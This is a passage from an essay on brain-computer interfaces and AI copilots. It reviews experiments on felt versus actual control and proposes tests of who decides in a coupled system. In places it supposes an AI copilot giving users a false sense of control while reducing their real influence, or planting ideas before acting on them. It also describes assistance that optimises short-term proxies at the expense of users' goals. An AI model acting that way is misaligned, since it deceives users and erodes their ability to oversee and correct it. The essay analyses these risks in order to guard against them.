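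The pairs did much better than that. One reason may be that the system waited for three matching readings in a row before it accepted a choice. Another may be that users could cancel a choice by clenching their jaw, which the software recognised 96 per cent of the time. Each choice had only two options, so cancelling one selected the other. A user could therefore, in principle, have controlled the whole meal order with jaw clenches, however the EEG decoder classified their brain activity.

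None of the fully automated trials ran out of time, so under the researchers' definition of failure, all five unsuccessful pairs must have received a wrong item. Under shared autonomy, users first selected the object by looking at it for up to three seconds, so a misread brain signal could only lead to the wrong action on the right object. Douglas and colleagues acknowledge that full automation might have compared differently if it had also used the eye tracker. Their experiment therefore doesn't establish whether shared autonomy is more reliable in general, but it does show that a capable robot can carry out the wrong task when it receives the user's choice through an unreliable signal.

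Participants generally preferred full automation because it took less effort, although some wanted more feedback and a way to intervene. Full automation was also the most restrictive mode, because the designers had to set the meals and the sequence of actions in advance. The same research group has since moved to an augmented-reality display, in which users select an object by looking at it and then imagine a movement to choose what to do with it. In *An Augmented Reality Brain-Robot Interface for Generalist Robot Arm Manipulation*, Zhang, Dossa and colleagues (2026) tested the system with 18 healthy people, who used it to take a drink, open a drawer and operate an oven. They rated its usability as good.

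### Clinicians working with an unreliable AI

In the UCLA experiment, a machine made up for a weak signal from the person, but an experiment without a BCI shows the reverse. Fischer, Robertshaw and colleagues (2026), in *Clinician-AI Collaboration in Endovascular Neurointerventions*, asked 11 doctors and two medical students to steer a thin wire through a 3D-printed model of a patient's arteries, as a specialist does when removing a clot after a stroke. The AI had learned the task only in simulation, where it succeeded 81 per cent of the time, compared with 23 per cent on the physical model.

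| Who controlled the wire | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Clinician, by hand | 100% |
| Clinician, through the robot | 95% |
| Clinician through the robot, with AI in charge while they held down a button | 97% |
| Clinician through the robot, with AI in charge for one fixed section | 92% |
| Clinician pushed, AI rotated | 92–97% |
| AI pushed, clinician rotated | 38% |
| AI alone | 23% |

The wire can only move forwards or backwards and turn around its own axis, and two of the modes gave one of these movements to the clinician and the other to the AI. The mode in which the clinician pushed the wire worked, since they could wait until the AI had turned the tip towards the right branch. The mode in which the AI pushed mostly failed. The AI sometimes advanced the wire before the clinician had finished turning it, and trapped it in the wrong branch. Although both modes divided the controls equally,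 an arbitration weight of one half would describe neither well, because the side that controlled forward movement could stop the wire from advancing.

Several combinations of clinician and AI succeeded about four times as often as the AI alone. Fischer and colleagues suggest that human involvement may be a lasting part of such systems, not just a safeguard until the AI improves. But the clinicians did about as well steering the robot without AI. They were also more than twice as fast by hand, though they always did those trials last and may have benefited from practice. Eight of the 11 ranked working by hand first. The experiment provides good evidence that skilled people can compensate for a poor AI, but no evidence that the AI improved their performance.

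The clinicians could do this because they had precise hand controls, a clear view of the wire and a button that stopped the AI as soon as they let go. Someone who could act only through the EEG signal used in the UCLA experiment would find it much harder to catch the same mistakes in time, so the people who most need a copilot because their signal is weak are also the least able to correct the copilot.

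### Assistance that drifts from what the user wants

The copilots in these experiments did not learn from their users during the trials. A system for everyday use probably would, and Nagarajan (2026), in *Slow-Fast Brain-Computer Interfaces*, describes how that could go wrong. Nagarajan's term is neuroadaptive overfitting. It means that the assistance adapts in ways that improve something easy to measure, such as speed, low effort or quick acceptance, while drifting from what the user wants in the longer run. The formal condition is

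ΔP_proximal(a) > 0 while ΔG_durable(a) < 0

Here, a is the assistance over time, and P_proximal is the short-term measure. G_durable is a goal that researchers specify in advance, such as whether users recognise the output as what they meant.

Suppose a speech implant offers to complete its user's sentences. Correcting the suggestions is tiring, so the user accepts some that are only roughly right. If the system treats every acceptance as a success, it may learn to offer more like them. The man with ALS who used a speech implant at home rated about a quarter of his sentences "mostly correct", so a system that learned from acceptance alone would have many chances to make this mistake.

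Nagarajan's definition excludes a copilot that has always helped too much, because its behaviour has not changed in response to the user. It also excludes errors that come only from the decoder.

The condition is clear enough to test, but it doesn't settle whether a change is bad for the user. Suppose a user's speed rises from 40 to 50 words a minute over several months, while the share of words they endorse falls from 90 to 80 per cent. This meets the condition if endorsement is the durable goal, yet the user now produces 40 endorsed words a minute instead of 36. They might welcome that trade in casual conversation but find it unacceptable when instructing a doctor. Nagarajan accepts that some users may deliberately choose speed over detailed control.

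To separate the effects of the assistance from errors in decoding, Nagarajan proposes holding the decoded signal fixed and varying only what happens next. Researchers could put the same decoded signal through three versions of a system:

1. the decoder alone
2. the decoder with automatic completion
3. the decoder with completion that takes its own uncertainty into account.

Users would then judge how well each result matched what they meant and whether they considered it their own. All three versions start from the same signal, so any consistent difference between them would come from the assistance.

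This should work well for text, because researchers can process the same recorded attempt at a sentence in all three ways. It would be harder with a cursor or a robotic arm, because once the copilot moves the cursor differently, the user reacts to the new position and the brain signal changes. A single comparison would also miss any drift, so researchers would have to follow users over time. Nagarajan suggests comparing fixed and adaptive assistance over longer periods, and withdrawing assistance to see how well users manage with less.

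Nagarajan proposes matching the speed of assistance to the evidence and the stakes. A system could finish an obvious word immediately, offer alternatives when it is less certain, and ask for confirmation before doing anything with serious consequences.

Nagarajan presents no data, so all of this is still a proposal. The article cites recent comparisons of autonomy levels as evidence that shared autonomy can better preserve users' sense of agency, but in Douglas and colleagues' experiment, no two modes differed significantly on that measure.

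### Goals that the machine did not expect

One paralysed man, 15 pairs of healthy adults and 13 people steering a wire are a small basis for conclusions about merger. The researchers also told participants what to aim for and chose goals that the machines could already handle, which a larger sample would not fix. The cursor copilot had the positions of all the targets, the kitchen robots had two foods and two drinks to fetch, and the AI that steered the wire had the location of the target artery. Clinicians sometimes let go of the button because the AI had entered the wrong branch, but both were still steering toward the same artery.

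The copilots also had no record of what their users normally wanted, so these trials could not produce a conflict between a user's habits and a new request, like the one in the example of the cup and the glass. Such a conflict could easily arise at home. The man in Card and colleagues' study used his implant's cursor for an average of two hours a day, which would give an adaptive copilot a lot to learn from.

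No trial tested what would happen if a user wanted to do something the machine was not designed to predict. The paralysed man at UCLA could choose any block and any cross, but with the copilot on he could not have put a block down on an empty part of the table, because the arm would release it only at a cross or at the block's original position.

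## Feeling in control and being in control

Someone who only wanted to move blocks to crosses would never notice the limits of UCLA's robotic arm, and could honestly say that it did whatever they asked.

That person could have a strong sense of agency, the experience of causing one's actions and their effects. But premise 3 is about actual control, which depends on what would have happened if the person had wanted something different, and people can't feel that. Experiments show that people can feel more control than they have, or less.

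### How researchers measure the feeling

Researchers usually measure the feeling of control by asking participants to rate it after a task, often on a scale from 1 to 7 or 1 to 9. People use such scales differently. According to *The Sense of Agency in Driving Automation* (Wen, Kuroki and Asama, 2019), participants who notice that an experiment has several conditions also tend to give each one a different rating, even if they feel the same in all of them.

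People also rate their control after the event, so their ratings can reflect how well things turned out. Oishi, Tanaka and Watanabe (2018), in *Feedback of action outcome retrospectively influences sense of agency*, had people steer a dot past obstacles to a target that kept changing unpredictably between white and blue. Reaching the target counted as a success if it was white at that moment and a failure if it was blue. People did almost exactly the same things either way, but they reported more control over the dot when they succeeded.

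Limerick, Coyle and Moore (2014), in *The experience of agency in human-computer interactions*, review an indirect measure called intentional binding. When people act voluntarily, the time between the act and its effect seems shorter than it is. This doesn't happen when the movement is involuntary. In the original procedure, participants watch a clock hand that goes round once every 2.56 seconds. They press a key whenever they like, hear a tone 250 milliseconds later, and report where the hand was when they pressed the key or when they heard the tone. Researchers compare these reports with the ones people give when they only press the key or only hear the tone. If someone places the keypress 20 milliseconds later and the tone 40 milliseconds earlier than in the comparison reports, the 250-millisecond gap seems to last 190 milliseconds. A simpler version asks people to estimate the length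 of the gap.

Intentional binding avoids some of the bias in ratings, because participants aren't asked about control. But it is noisy, takes many trials, and suits a single keypress better than continuous steering. Researchers also disagree about what it measures. It matches people's ratings in some studies and not in others, and it may partly reflect how people perceive causes and effects in general. In one experiment that Limerick and colleagues describe, a tone was very likely to follow each keypress, and people showed binding even on the trials when no tone came, apparently because they strongly expected one.

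Both measures can accurately capture the feeling of control without showing whether the person has control, because neither tests whether a different wish would have led to a different result.

### Why a match feels like control

*Neurocomputational Mechanisms of Sense of Agency* (Dutta, 2025) summarises the best-known explanation of the feeling of control, the comparator account. The brain uses a copy of each motor command to predict how the movement will look, sound and feel, and compares this prediction with the actual sensations. When they match, the person feels that they caused the effect, but the feeling weakens if the effect comes late or differs from the prediction. The same process may explain why people can't tickle themselves, since the brain expects the touch and dampens the sensation.

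The comparison seems to allow fairly large mismatches. Limerick and colleagues cite an experiment in which people moved a cursor with a joystick while the experimenters bent the cursor's path. People attributed the movement to someone else once the cursor strayed by more than 50 degrees.

On this account, the feeling of control comes from a match between what a person expects and what happens, which can occur even when the person has no influence. For example, a child in the back seat who knows the road by heart can turn a toy steering wheel just before every bend. The car then goes where the child expects, although the toy wheel has no effect on it.

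Predicting one's own movements can't be the whole explanation, because people sometimes feel agency without moving. *The Sense of Agency during Continuous Action* (Wen, Yamashita and Asama, 2015) describes an experiment by Daniel Wegner and colleagues in which participants stood still in front of a mirror while a helper right behind them, with arms stretched out, made a series of movements. When participants heard an instruction before each movement, they reported some control over the helper's hands, although they had sent no commands to their own muscles.

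The participants presumably knew whose arms they were looking at, and ratings are easy to sway, so this doesn't prove that anyone was truly deceived. But it suggests that having a matching thought just before an act can add to the feeling of having caused it. An AI could routinely produce that sequence through a two-way implant by putting an idea into the user's mind and then acting on it.

Many researchers now think that the brain judges who caused something by combining several kinds of evidence, including motor predictions, earlier thoughts and the result, and giving the most weight to the most reliable. Precision weighting combines two estimates of a target's position in much the same way. If these researchers are right, people should judge their own control by the outcome when they can't tell exactly what their commands are doing.

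### When the machine takes over part of the work

In many experiments, people feel less in control as a machine does more. Berberian, Sarrazin and colleagues (2012), in *Automation Technology and Sense of Control*, asked 13 people with no particular flying expertise to supervise a simulated aircraft. When another aircraft blocked the route, avoiding it meant choosing a new heading, entering it with a scroll wheel and pressing a button to carry it out. The researchers automated the choice, then the entry, and finally the button press, leaving the participant only to watch. A message appeared 0.75 to 2.25 seconds later, showing whether the manoeuvre had worked.

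With each extra step the computer took over, participants gave themselves less credit for avoiding the conflict. They also estimated a longer delay between the command and the message, which indicates weaker binding. The two measures agreed closely, with an average correlation of −0.84, though each participant's correlation was calculated from only four data points.

Participants pressed the same button in three of the four modes, but they felt less agency when they approved a heading the computer had already chosen and entered than when they made the decision themselves. Here, their sense of control matched the control they actually had.

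In *The Sense of Agency in Assistive Robotics Using Shared Autonomy*, Collier, Narayan and Admoni (2025) found a similar decline with a robotic arm. Their 24 participants used a joystick to steer the arm towards an object, and the robot blended its own direction with theirs. The joystick still set the speed, so the arm moved only while the user was pushing.

In one part of the study, participants repeatedly reached for a small can without knowing how much the robot was helping. They rated reaches in which the robot's share of control over the arm's direction was 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100 per cent. For each, they said how far they agreed with four statements, such as that the arm moved as if it was "obeying my will", or that it did not move as they intended. On all four, participants reported a weaker sense of agency as the robot's share rose. Most could tell when the share differed by 20 percentage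 points, but not when it differed by 10.

The arm generally took a more direct path when the robot did more of the steering. People tended to feel more in control when the arm performed worse, taking a longer path (a correlation of 0.52 between path length and sense of agency). But on some reaches where the robot did much of the steering, the path was nearly ideal and people still rated their sense of agency as better than neutral.

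Everyone was reaching for the same can, and the robot had its location, so giving the robot a larger share of control did not stop anyone from reaching it. But people had less influence over the route, which was enough to weaken their feeling of being in control.

Collier and colleagues suggest that a robot could estimate the user's feeling of control in real time from the angle between the user's command and the command the robot carries out. Suppose the user pushes forwards while the robot's own command is to go left at the same speed. If the robot's share of control is 50 per cent, the arm moves 45 degrees away from the user's push, and at 75 per cent it moves about 72 degrees away. Users gave lower ratings when the angle was larger, as the comparator account predicts. But if the user happens to push in the robot's direction, the angle is zero even when the robot's share is 100 per cent.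 An engineer therefore could not tell from the angle alone whether the robot was following the user or ignoring a user who happened to agree with it.

In the other part of the study, participants set the robot's share themselves with a dial while they grasped a thin water bottle or a golf ball on a tee. The dial started at 50 per cent. In two-thirds of the 192 trials, it stayed at one setting throughout. The average setting was at or near 50 per cent in just over half of the trials, about 100 per cent in a fifth and zero in only 5 per cent. The starting position may have influenced people, and adjusting a dial while steering takes effort. Still, participants rarely took full control, even though they could have switched the help off and the researchers had told them that speed didn't matter.

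People who need such robots may feel differently. Collier and colleagues describe a study by Kim and colleagues (2012) in which people with spinal cord injuries compared steering an assistive robot by hand with using a fully automatic mode over three weeks. The automatic mode took significantly less effort, but average satisfaction at the end was higher for steering by hand. In a study of robot-assisted feeding, people with mobility impairments also tended to prefer modes that took more work but gave them more control. These results suggest that users value more than convenience, though satisfaction and preference are not the same as a sense of agency.

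### Who programmed the robot

The feeling also depends on who else is involved. Yang, Patel and colleagues (2025), in *Preserving Sense of Agency*, showed 21 people a video of a household robot and asked them to imagine four versions of it. Participants rated each version on six questions about matters such as control, free will and responsibility. The researchers then fitted a statistical model to the ratings:

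rating = 3.37 − 0.87A − 2.00T + 0.98AT

Here A is 1 if the robot acts by itself and 0 if someone steers it. T is 1 if a third party programs or steers it and 0 if the user does. The model gives these ratings on a scale from 1 to 5:

| Robot | Who programs or steers it | Predicted sense of agency |
|---|---|---|
| Steered by the user | User | 3.4 |
| Acts by itself, after the user has taught it | User | 2.5 |
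| Acts by itself, as the maker designed it | Manufacturer | 1.5 |
| Steered remotely by a professional | Outside operator | 1.4 |

Yang and colleagues conclude that people can keep their sense of agency over an autonomous robot if they program it themselves. When someone was steering, involving a third party lowered the rating by about two points, more than twice the drop from letting a user-taught robot act by itself.

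That conclusion is a little generous, since 2.5 is below the middle of the scale. In the description of the user-taught robot, participants could also take over with a controller if they didn't like what it did. Some of that robot's advantage over the manufacturer's robot may therefore have come from the override rather than the teaching.

Trust also had a large effect. The predicted rating was 1.25 points higher when participants trusted the third party. This would raise the rating for the remotely steered robot to 2.6, slightly above that for the robot taught by its users. Trusting the operator may be sensible, but the operator is still the one moving the robot. An AI joined to someone's brain would probably come from a company, and if the pattern held, customers who trusted the company would feel more in charge of its product.

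Participants also ranked the robots for particular tasks and wanted more control when the risks were greater. For watering plants and fetching the mail, they mostly preferred the robots that acted by themselves. For preparing a snack for a child with allergies or fetching medicine after surgery, they overwhelmingly chose the robot they steered themselves and ranked the manufacturer's autonomous robot last. Preferences were more mixed for tasks involving loved ones. Some participants wanted a human operator to feed the dog or play board games with an ill mother, while those who distrusted outside operators preferred a robot they had taught.

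Nobody in this study used a robot. The researchers recruited participants aged 18 to 34 at a university, and all but three were women. Their answers show how people like them expect to feel, and those feelings may change once they have a robot in the kitchen.

### Feeling more control while having less

In the main experiment by Wen and colleagues in 2015, people felt more in control when a computer took some of their control away. Seventeen students steered a moving dot into a square by pressing two keys, which turned it left or right. The dot responded after a delay of 0.1, 0.4 or 0.7 seconds. On half the trials, once the dot was heading roughly towards the square, the computer silently ignored any command that would have turned it further away.

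The computer dropped 31.5 per cent of commands at the shortest delay, 43.5 per cent at the middle one and 50.4 per cent at the longest. Only one student noticed that the dot failed to respond to many commands when it was heading for the square. At the two longer delays, the students reached the square faster with this help and rated their control higher. At the shortest delay, the help made no significant difference to their speed or ratings.

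In one sense the students had gained control, since they got where they wanted to go more quickly. But for much of the trial, the computer would have kept the dot on course for the square even if a student had tried to turn away. The students had no reason to try, since they were all aiming for the square.

Ueda, Nakashima and Kumada (2021), in *Influence of levels of automation on the sense of agency*, tested how far this effect goes. Participants used a joystick to keep a cursor at the centre of a bar that moved unpredictably from side to side. The computer reduced their error by a fixed percentage without telling them. If a is the level of automation, the position of the cursor on the screen was in effect

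cursor = a × centre of bar + (1 − a) × joystick position

This is the linear blend used in shared control, where the person's arbitration weight is 1 − a. At 90 per cent automation, a joystick movement that would normally move the cursor 10 cm moves it 1 cm.

In the first experiment, 30 people felt more control with 33 per cent automation than with none. Raising automation to 66 per cent did not increase the feeling further. With full automation, when the joystick did nothing, they felt less control than when steering unaided, although they rated their performance highly. In a second experiment, another 30 people steered with 80 to 95 per cent automation. Their feeling of control began to decline only above 90 per cent, by which point the computer had removed about nine-tenths of their influence over the cursor's position.

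Ueda and colleagues also had the computer make the errors larger. Ratings of control did not fall significantly when it increased the errors by a third, but did when it increased them by two-thirds. This is some reassurance that people notice when a machine is working against them, at least if they can see the target and the machine interferes enough.

Two differences between the experiments may explain why these results seem to contradict the ones from the flight simulator and the robotic arm. Wen's and Ueda's participants kept steering throughout, whereas Berberian's had fewer steps to perform as the automation increased. The experiments also differed in how clearly people could tell what their own commands were doing. When a joystick moves an arm immediately, people can see it veer away from their push, but when a dot responds 0.7 seconds late, they can't easily match each keypress to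 a turn, so they judge by whether the dot reaches the square. Secrecy seems to matter less, because a later study cited by Ueda and colleagues found the same increase when participants knew about the help.

*Effect of External Force on Agency in Physical Human-Machine Interaction* (Endo, Fröhner and colleagues, 2020) found something similar when a machine moved people's hands. Twenty-two participants pushed a handle to steer a cursor towards one of three targets, and the cursor followed 0.3 to 0.7 seconds later. On some trials a motor pushed the handle towards the correct target, and on others towards a wrong one. People felt more agency when the motor pushed towards the correct target, even though they contributed less to the movement.

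Brain-computer interfaces tend to be slow and noisy, so users may often have to judge from the results how much control they have. An AI copilot that improved the results could then make users feel more in control while reducing their actual share of it.

Designers can also create the feeling of control deliberately. *Explicit Sense of Agency in an Automatic Control Situation* (Nakashima and Kumada, 2020) says that it is important to study how to maintain a sense of agency "(illusorily)" while a machine is in control. For *Task-irrelevant object response to action enhances the sense of agency* (2022), the same researchers asked people to stop a moving circle near a goal by pressing a key. On 86 per cent of trials the circle stopped by itself whatever they did, and the researchers had warned them that this would happen. On half of those trials, the circle flashed white when they pressed the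 key. The flash did not affect the stop, but people felt more agency over the stop when they saw it.

### Feeling less control than one has

People can also be in control without feeling that they are. Limerick and colleagues describe an experiment by Obhi and Hall in which a participant and a hidden partner could each press a key to cause a tone. After each tone, the participant learned who had caused it. Participants with a human partner showed intentional binding whether or not they had caused the tone. Participants who thought their partner was a computer showed none, even when they knew they had caused the tone.

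These people had caused an effect and knew it, but the indirect measure detected no sense of agency. Obhi and Hall speculate that people paired with a computer subconsciously believe they have no control. Or binding may have been measuring something else, such as how people think about partners.

Other experiments had similar results. Wen and colleagues report in their review of driving automation that the presence of a robot can reduce people's sense of agency even when they have full control. Limerick and colleagues describe a study in which people still showed binding when a computer gave them mild help pointing with a mouse. With more help, the effect broke down, even when the computer did exactly what they intended.

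For a merged person, underestimating their control would probably be less dangerous than overestimating it. They may give up a useful device or blame it for their own mistakes, but a person who overestimates their control has no reason to look for a problem.

### A robotic hand that people moved by thought

Caspar, De Beir and colleagues (2021), in *How using brain-machine interfaces influences the human sense of agency*, tested the feeling of control in people using a brain-computer interface. Participants wore an EEG cap and imagined moving their right hand. When the software detected this, a robotic hand on the table pressed a key, and a tone followed. For comparison, participants also pressed the key with their own finger. In both cases they estimated the delay between the keypress and the tone.

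The comparator account suggests that the robotic hand should feel less like one's own doing, because the muscles send back no signals that the brain could check against its prediction. But across the 27 people in the first study, the estimated delays did not differ significantly on average between the two hands, although people judged the shortest delay to be shorter with their own hand than with the robotic one (210 milliseconds compared with 290) and the longest to be longer (624 compared with 541). The study also had no condition in which the hand moved without anyone trying to move it, so Caspar and colleagues acknowledge that they can't say how strong the sense of agency was, only that it was similar on average for both hands.

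A different result from these experiments supports the idea that people can tell how much control they have. Participants rated how closely the robotic hand's movements followed their will, and those with more accurate decoders gave higher ratings, even though nobody had told them the accuracy. Caspar and colleagues replicated this with 30 new people, and suggest that the sense of agency over such devices may not be illusory.

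People felt more in control when the decoder was more accurate, but the relationship was weak. Accuracy explained about 19 per cent of the variation in felt control in the first study (standardised coefficient 0.44) and 9 per cent in the second (0.30). In the second study, average accuracy rose from 59.5 per cent on the first day to 61.7 per cent on the next, but felt control did not change significantly. These decoders were not much better than guessing, which is right half of the time, so a wider range of accuracy might have produced a stronger relationship.

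The robotic hand also had no AI copilot. It could move at the right or wrong time, and people noticed some of the mistakes. A copilot that guessed its user's goal would remove many of the visible mistakes, including some that would have shown the user that the decoder was not picking up their intentions.

### What a report of being in charge is worth

If a merged person said that they were in charge, this would be weak evidence that premise 3 was true of them. A report is useful evidence only if people who lack control would be much less likely to give it. Suppose that 90 per cent of people whose own part decides would say they were in charge, and so would 80 per cent of people whose part does not decide. For someone who started with even odds, hearing such a report would raise the probability that the person decides only to

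0.9 / (0.9 + 0.8) ≈ 0.53

With the same figures, a report of *not* being in charge would lower the probability to 0.1 / (0.1 + 0.2), or 33 per cent, so it would be stronger evidence than a report of being in charge.

These percentages are invented, but there is reason to expect the two groups to sound alike. A well-designed merger would supply most of what strengthens the feeling of control in experiments. The person would take part continuously, the results would usually be good, and the system would respond visibly to whatever the person did. If the AI could also stimulate the brain, its suggestions might arrive as thoughts just before it acted on them. An AI could do all of this while leaving its user very little actual control.

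A person also couldn't tell from feeling in control whether the AI had influenced what they wanted. The researchers in these experiments told participants which can, square or target to aim for. The people who wrote essays with a slanted assistant in Bhat and colleagues' study had no such assigned goal, and they felt in control even as the suggestions changed what they wrote about.

A defender of merger could answer that people have no better evidence about their ordinary decisions. We also infer, sometimes wrongly, that we caused our own actions, and nobody concludes from Wegner's mirror experiment that people never control their hands. This is true, but we also have evidence that when people change their minds about where to reach, their hands change direction to match. Supporters of merger would need the same kind of evidence about a joined system, from tests that do not rely on what people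 report.

### Why the feeling still matters

The feeling of control may be worth having even if it is poor evidence of actual control. Yang and colleagues cite research that links a greater sense of control to better physical health and psychological well-being in older adults. They worry that a household robot could leave its user worse off by taking this sense away, however well it did the chores. Collier and colleagues add that people may misuse or abandon a device they don't feel in control of.

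The feeling of control may also affect whether people step in when something goes wrong. *The reliability of assistance systems modulates the sense of control* describes the sense of agency as an important motivation for human behaviour. Ueda and colleagues cite the Three Mile Island nuclear accident and the crash of Air France Flight 447 as cases suggesting that operators may be unable to retake control when automation fails. Some researchers have proposed that losing the sense of agency is one cause of this problem.

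In their review of driving, Wen and colleagues describe drivers who failed to prevent a crash even though the car had successfully reminded them to hold the wheel and watch the road. Drivers using cruise control also braked more slowly in an emergency than drivers who controlled their speed themselves. If a sense of agency keeps people alert, it could help them use the control they have.

The evidence for this is mostly indirect. Wen and colleagues think the slow braking probably came from a lack of physical preparation and the time it takes to switch tasks, either of which could happen however much in control the driver felt. People who do less of the driving usually also feel less in control, so it is hard to tell which of the two slows their reactions.

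A machine can help people without taking away their feeling of control. Wen and colleagues cite a remotely operated construction machine that blended an ideal path with the operator's own. The operator performed better and felt about as much agency as when steering by hand. A version that helped by heading for the goal greatly weakened this sense of agency.

A false sense of control could make people less likely to intervene. Nearly all the students whose commands the computer dropped failed to notice, so they had no reason to try to take back control. The flash in Nakashima and Kumada's experiment has the same drawback. In a car that brakes by itself, a light that came on whenever the driver touched the pedal might keep the driver involved, but it might also convince them that the pedal was working when it wasn't.

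## Tests for who decides in a coupled system

We can test who decides in a coupled system by seeing what happens when the person wants something the machine would not have done by itself. Similarly, a driver who doubts the brake pedal should press it when the car would otherwise keep going, rather than rely on the brake light.

Nothing in this method depends on what the user feels. *Brain-Computer Interface tool use and the Contemplation Conundrum* (2025) distinguishes explaining why a user experiences something as an action from explaining when it really is one, and looks for the answer in the user's intentions. Intentions are necessary, but someone can fully intend what happens without having any part in bringing it about. Four tests cover what else is needed:

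1. The difference test: if the person had wanted something else, would they have got that instead?
2. The override test: can the person stop or overrule the machine in time, even when the machine is confident?
3. The rule test: who sets the arbitration rule, and who can change it?
4. The independence test: did the person form the wish independently of the machine?

Each test applies to one decision at a time, because a person may decide which object a robotic arm fetches but not how the arm reaches it.

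### The difference test

For a choice between a cup and a glass, we can score a person's control as

control = P(glass | wants glass) − P(glass | wants cup)

where each P is the probability that the machine brings the glass, given what the person wants. A score of 1 means that they always get what they want, and 0 means that their wish makes no difference. A robot that always brings the cup, because its user nearly always wants it, scores 0 even if it is right nine times out of ten. A robot that obeys a decoder with 80 per cent accuracy scores 0.8 − 0.2, or 0.6.

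The trials have to include wishes that the machine would not predict. *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) describes an image classifier that learned to tell wolves from huskies by detecting snow, which appeared in most of the wolf photographs. It would have labelled a husky in the snow as a wolf. Similarly, a kitchen robot that makes coffee every morning because it is eight o'clock will seem to follow its owner's wishes until a morning when the owner wants tea.

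Longer-term wishes matter too. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (Baum, Kiener and colleagues, 2026) uses an example from earlier work in which a self-driving car responds perfectly to every immediate reason to brake, merge or give way, but neglects the driver's plan to get home safely rather than quickly. An experimenter who varied only the immediate commands would miss this failure.

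The best-known objection to such tests comes from a thought experiment that the philosopher Harry Frankfurt introduced in 1969. In one version, Jones thinks about an election and votes for a candidate. Jones doesn't know that a device in his brain would have forced the same vote if he had been about to choose differently. The device never acted, so Jones seems to have decided for himself, yet he scores 0 on the difference test.

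Philosophers have used such cases to argue that people can be responsible for what they do even if they could not have done otherwise. John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza, whose theory Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven adapt, judge responsibility by the process that actually led to the action, which in this case was Jones's own thinking. That may be the right way to decide whether to blame Jones for his vote, but he does not control it, because the device would override him if he chose differently from what it was set to produce. Supporters of merger promise that people will stay in control, so they need to use the difference test.

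### The override test

People change their minds, notice mistakes and learn new facts after a machine has started to act. They can do something about it only if

time to notice + time to decide + time to signal < time until the action is irreversible

Suppose someone takes a second to notice that a powered wheelchair is turning the wrong way, half a second to decide to stop it, and another second and a half to get "stop" through a noisy interface. At one metre a second, the wheelchair travels three metres before the command gets through, which is harmless in a park but dangerous at the top of a staircase.

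Designers can also change how late a user can intervene. *Control and Ownership of Neuroprosthetic Speech* (Maslen and Rainey, 2020) compares speech implants with predictive text on a phone. Someone sending a text can see the suggested words, reject them, and communicate nothing until they press "send". An implant that speaks continuously leaves no time to review a draft, so Maslen and Rainey suggest a veto command that halts speech partway through. They expect it to become more valuable as more of the process becomes automatic, though it can't take back words people have already heard.

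A stop signal should work regardless of what the machine has estimated, for example by cutting power to the motor. If the machine instead weighs the signal as one more piece of evidence, the override will be weakest when the machine is confidently wrong. To test this, experimenters should deliberately make the machine confident in the wrong goal and see whether users can stop it.

A quick override is not always desirable. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe collision-avoidance systems that make aircraft swerve away from each other. Pilots can override these systems, but by default defer to them when there is only a split second to act. A pilot who knows what the system does and accepts this arrangement beforehand has decided to let it act in that moment, even if they can't change the decision then.

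### The rule test

A user might pass the first two tests only because the manufacturer currently allows it. The manufacturer may be able to increase the machine's share of control with a software update. This test therefore covers who can see the arbitration rule, who can change it, and whether the user can refuse a change.

Setting the rule can also give people control over more decisions than they have time to make. Baum and colleagues imagine the head of a research group whose AI agent handles dozens of emails an hour. Approving every reply would defeat the agent's purpose, and reviewing overall patterns afterwards would be too crude to protect confidential work. They propose that the researcher specify rules, values and when the agent must ask for help, then read its records and revise the instructions. As long as the agent follows her instructions, she decides what kinds of reply it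 may send, even though she never sees most of the replies.

A merged person could not review every contribution from the AI either, so they would need something similar and the legal right to use it. *A Moratorium on Implantable Non-Medical Neurotech* (2025) discusses whether manufacturers should keep their property rights in a device, and in the AI that runs it, after it has become part of someone's body. *How I became myself after merging with a computer* (2023) describes a patient who gained new abilities to act through a brain implant and lost them when the device was removed, which is a reason to settle the question early.

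### The independence test

A machine could carry out its user's every wish and still decide what happens, by determining what the user wishes for. Nobody forms wishes free of all influence, so the test can't require that. Instead, experimenters can vary what the machine favours and measure how the person's wish changes:

influence = P(wants A | machine favours A) − P(wants A | machine favours B)

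High influence is not always a problem. If a navigation system reports that a bridge has collapsed, nearly every driver will rightly want another route. Influence is acceptable if it works through reasons the person can check, and if they would still accept the result after learning how the machine had affected them.

Manipulation fails this condition, although the resulting action may look normal. In *The foundational role of autonomy for brain-computer interfaces*, Richter (2026) discusses a good person who has been brainwashed into doing bad things. The victim has beliefs, makes plans and carries them out intentionally, so we would have to look at where their wishes came from to see that anything was wrong.

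### When stimulation changes what people want

The closest evidence from implants comes from deep brain stimulation. Surgeons place electrodes in selected areas of the brain, and a stimulator in the chest sends a weak current through them. Doctors use the treatment mainly for movement disorders such as Parkinson's disease. Some patients have told researchers "I feel like a robot" or "I feel like an electric doll". Richter takes these remarks as evidence that a self can feel cut off from its own actions.

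Gilbert's slides, *The psychological impacts of implantable brain-computer interfaces on human agency and autonomy*, quote a 1999 report from the New England Journal of Medicine. During stimulation, an alert patient began to cry and said that she no longer wished to live. The feelings disappeared within about 90 seconds after doctors turned off the current. The device had therefore changed what she wanted, at least briefly, without giving her any reason for the change.

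Lasting changes are harder to establish. Pugh (2020), in *Clarifying the Normative Significance of ‘Personality Changes’ Following Deep Brain Stimulation*, mentions patients who developed hypersexuality or reported more apathy, but says that researchers disagree about whether stimulation changes personality or autonomy, and whether such changes would matter. In the interviews for *Parkinson’s Disease and Deep Brain Stimulation Have an Impact on My Life* (2021), a few patients and relatives described impulsiveness, irritability or excessive euphoria. Some changes passed within months and others remained. Some exaggerated traits that had appeared earlier in the disease, so stimulation may not have been the original cause.

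Wilt, Merner and colleagues (2021), in *Does Personality Change Follow Deep Brain Stimulation in Parkinson's Disease Patients?*, list the lack of randomised trials as a general weakness of the evidence. Whether stimulation changes personality also depends on how personality is defined. *Becoming more oneself?* (2017) discusses a proposal to treat sensory and motor processes as part of personality. Under that definition, a treatment that stops a tremor changes the patient's personality. One philosopher has drawn broad conclusions from a single patient's testimony, which Richter warns against.

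Some treatments are meant to change what a patient wants. When doctors stimulate the brain of someone with severe depression, they hope the patient will want to do things again. If the treatment works, the patient would fail a test that prohibits any change in wishes, but may pass one that requires them to accept the change and understand its cause.

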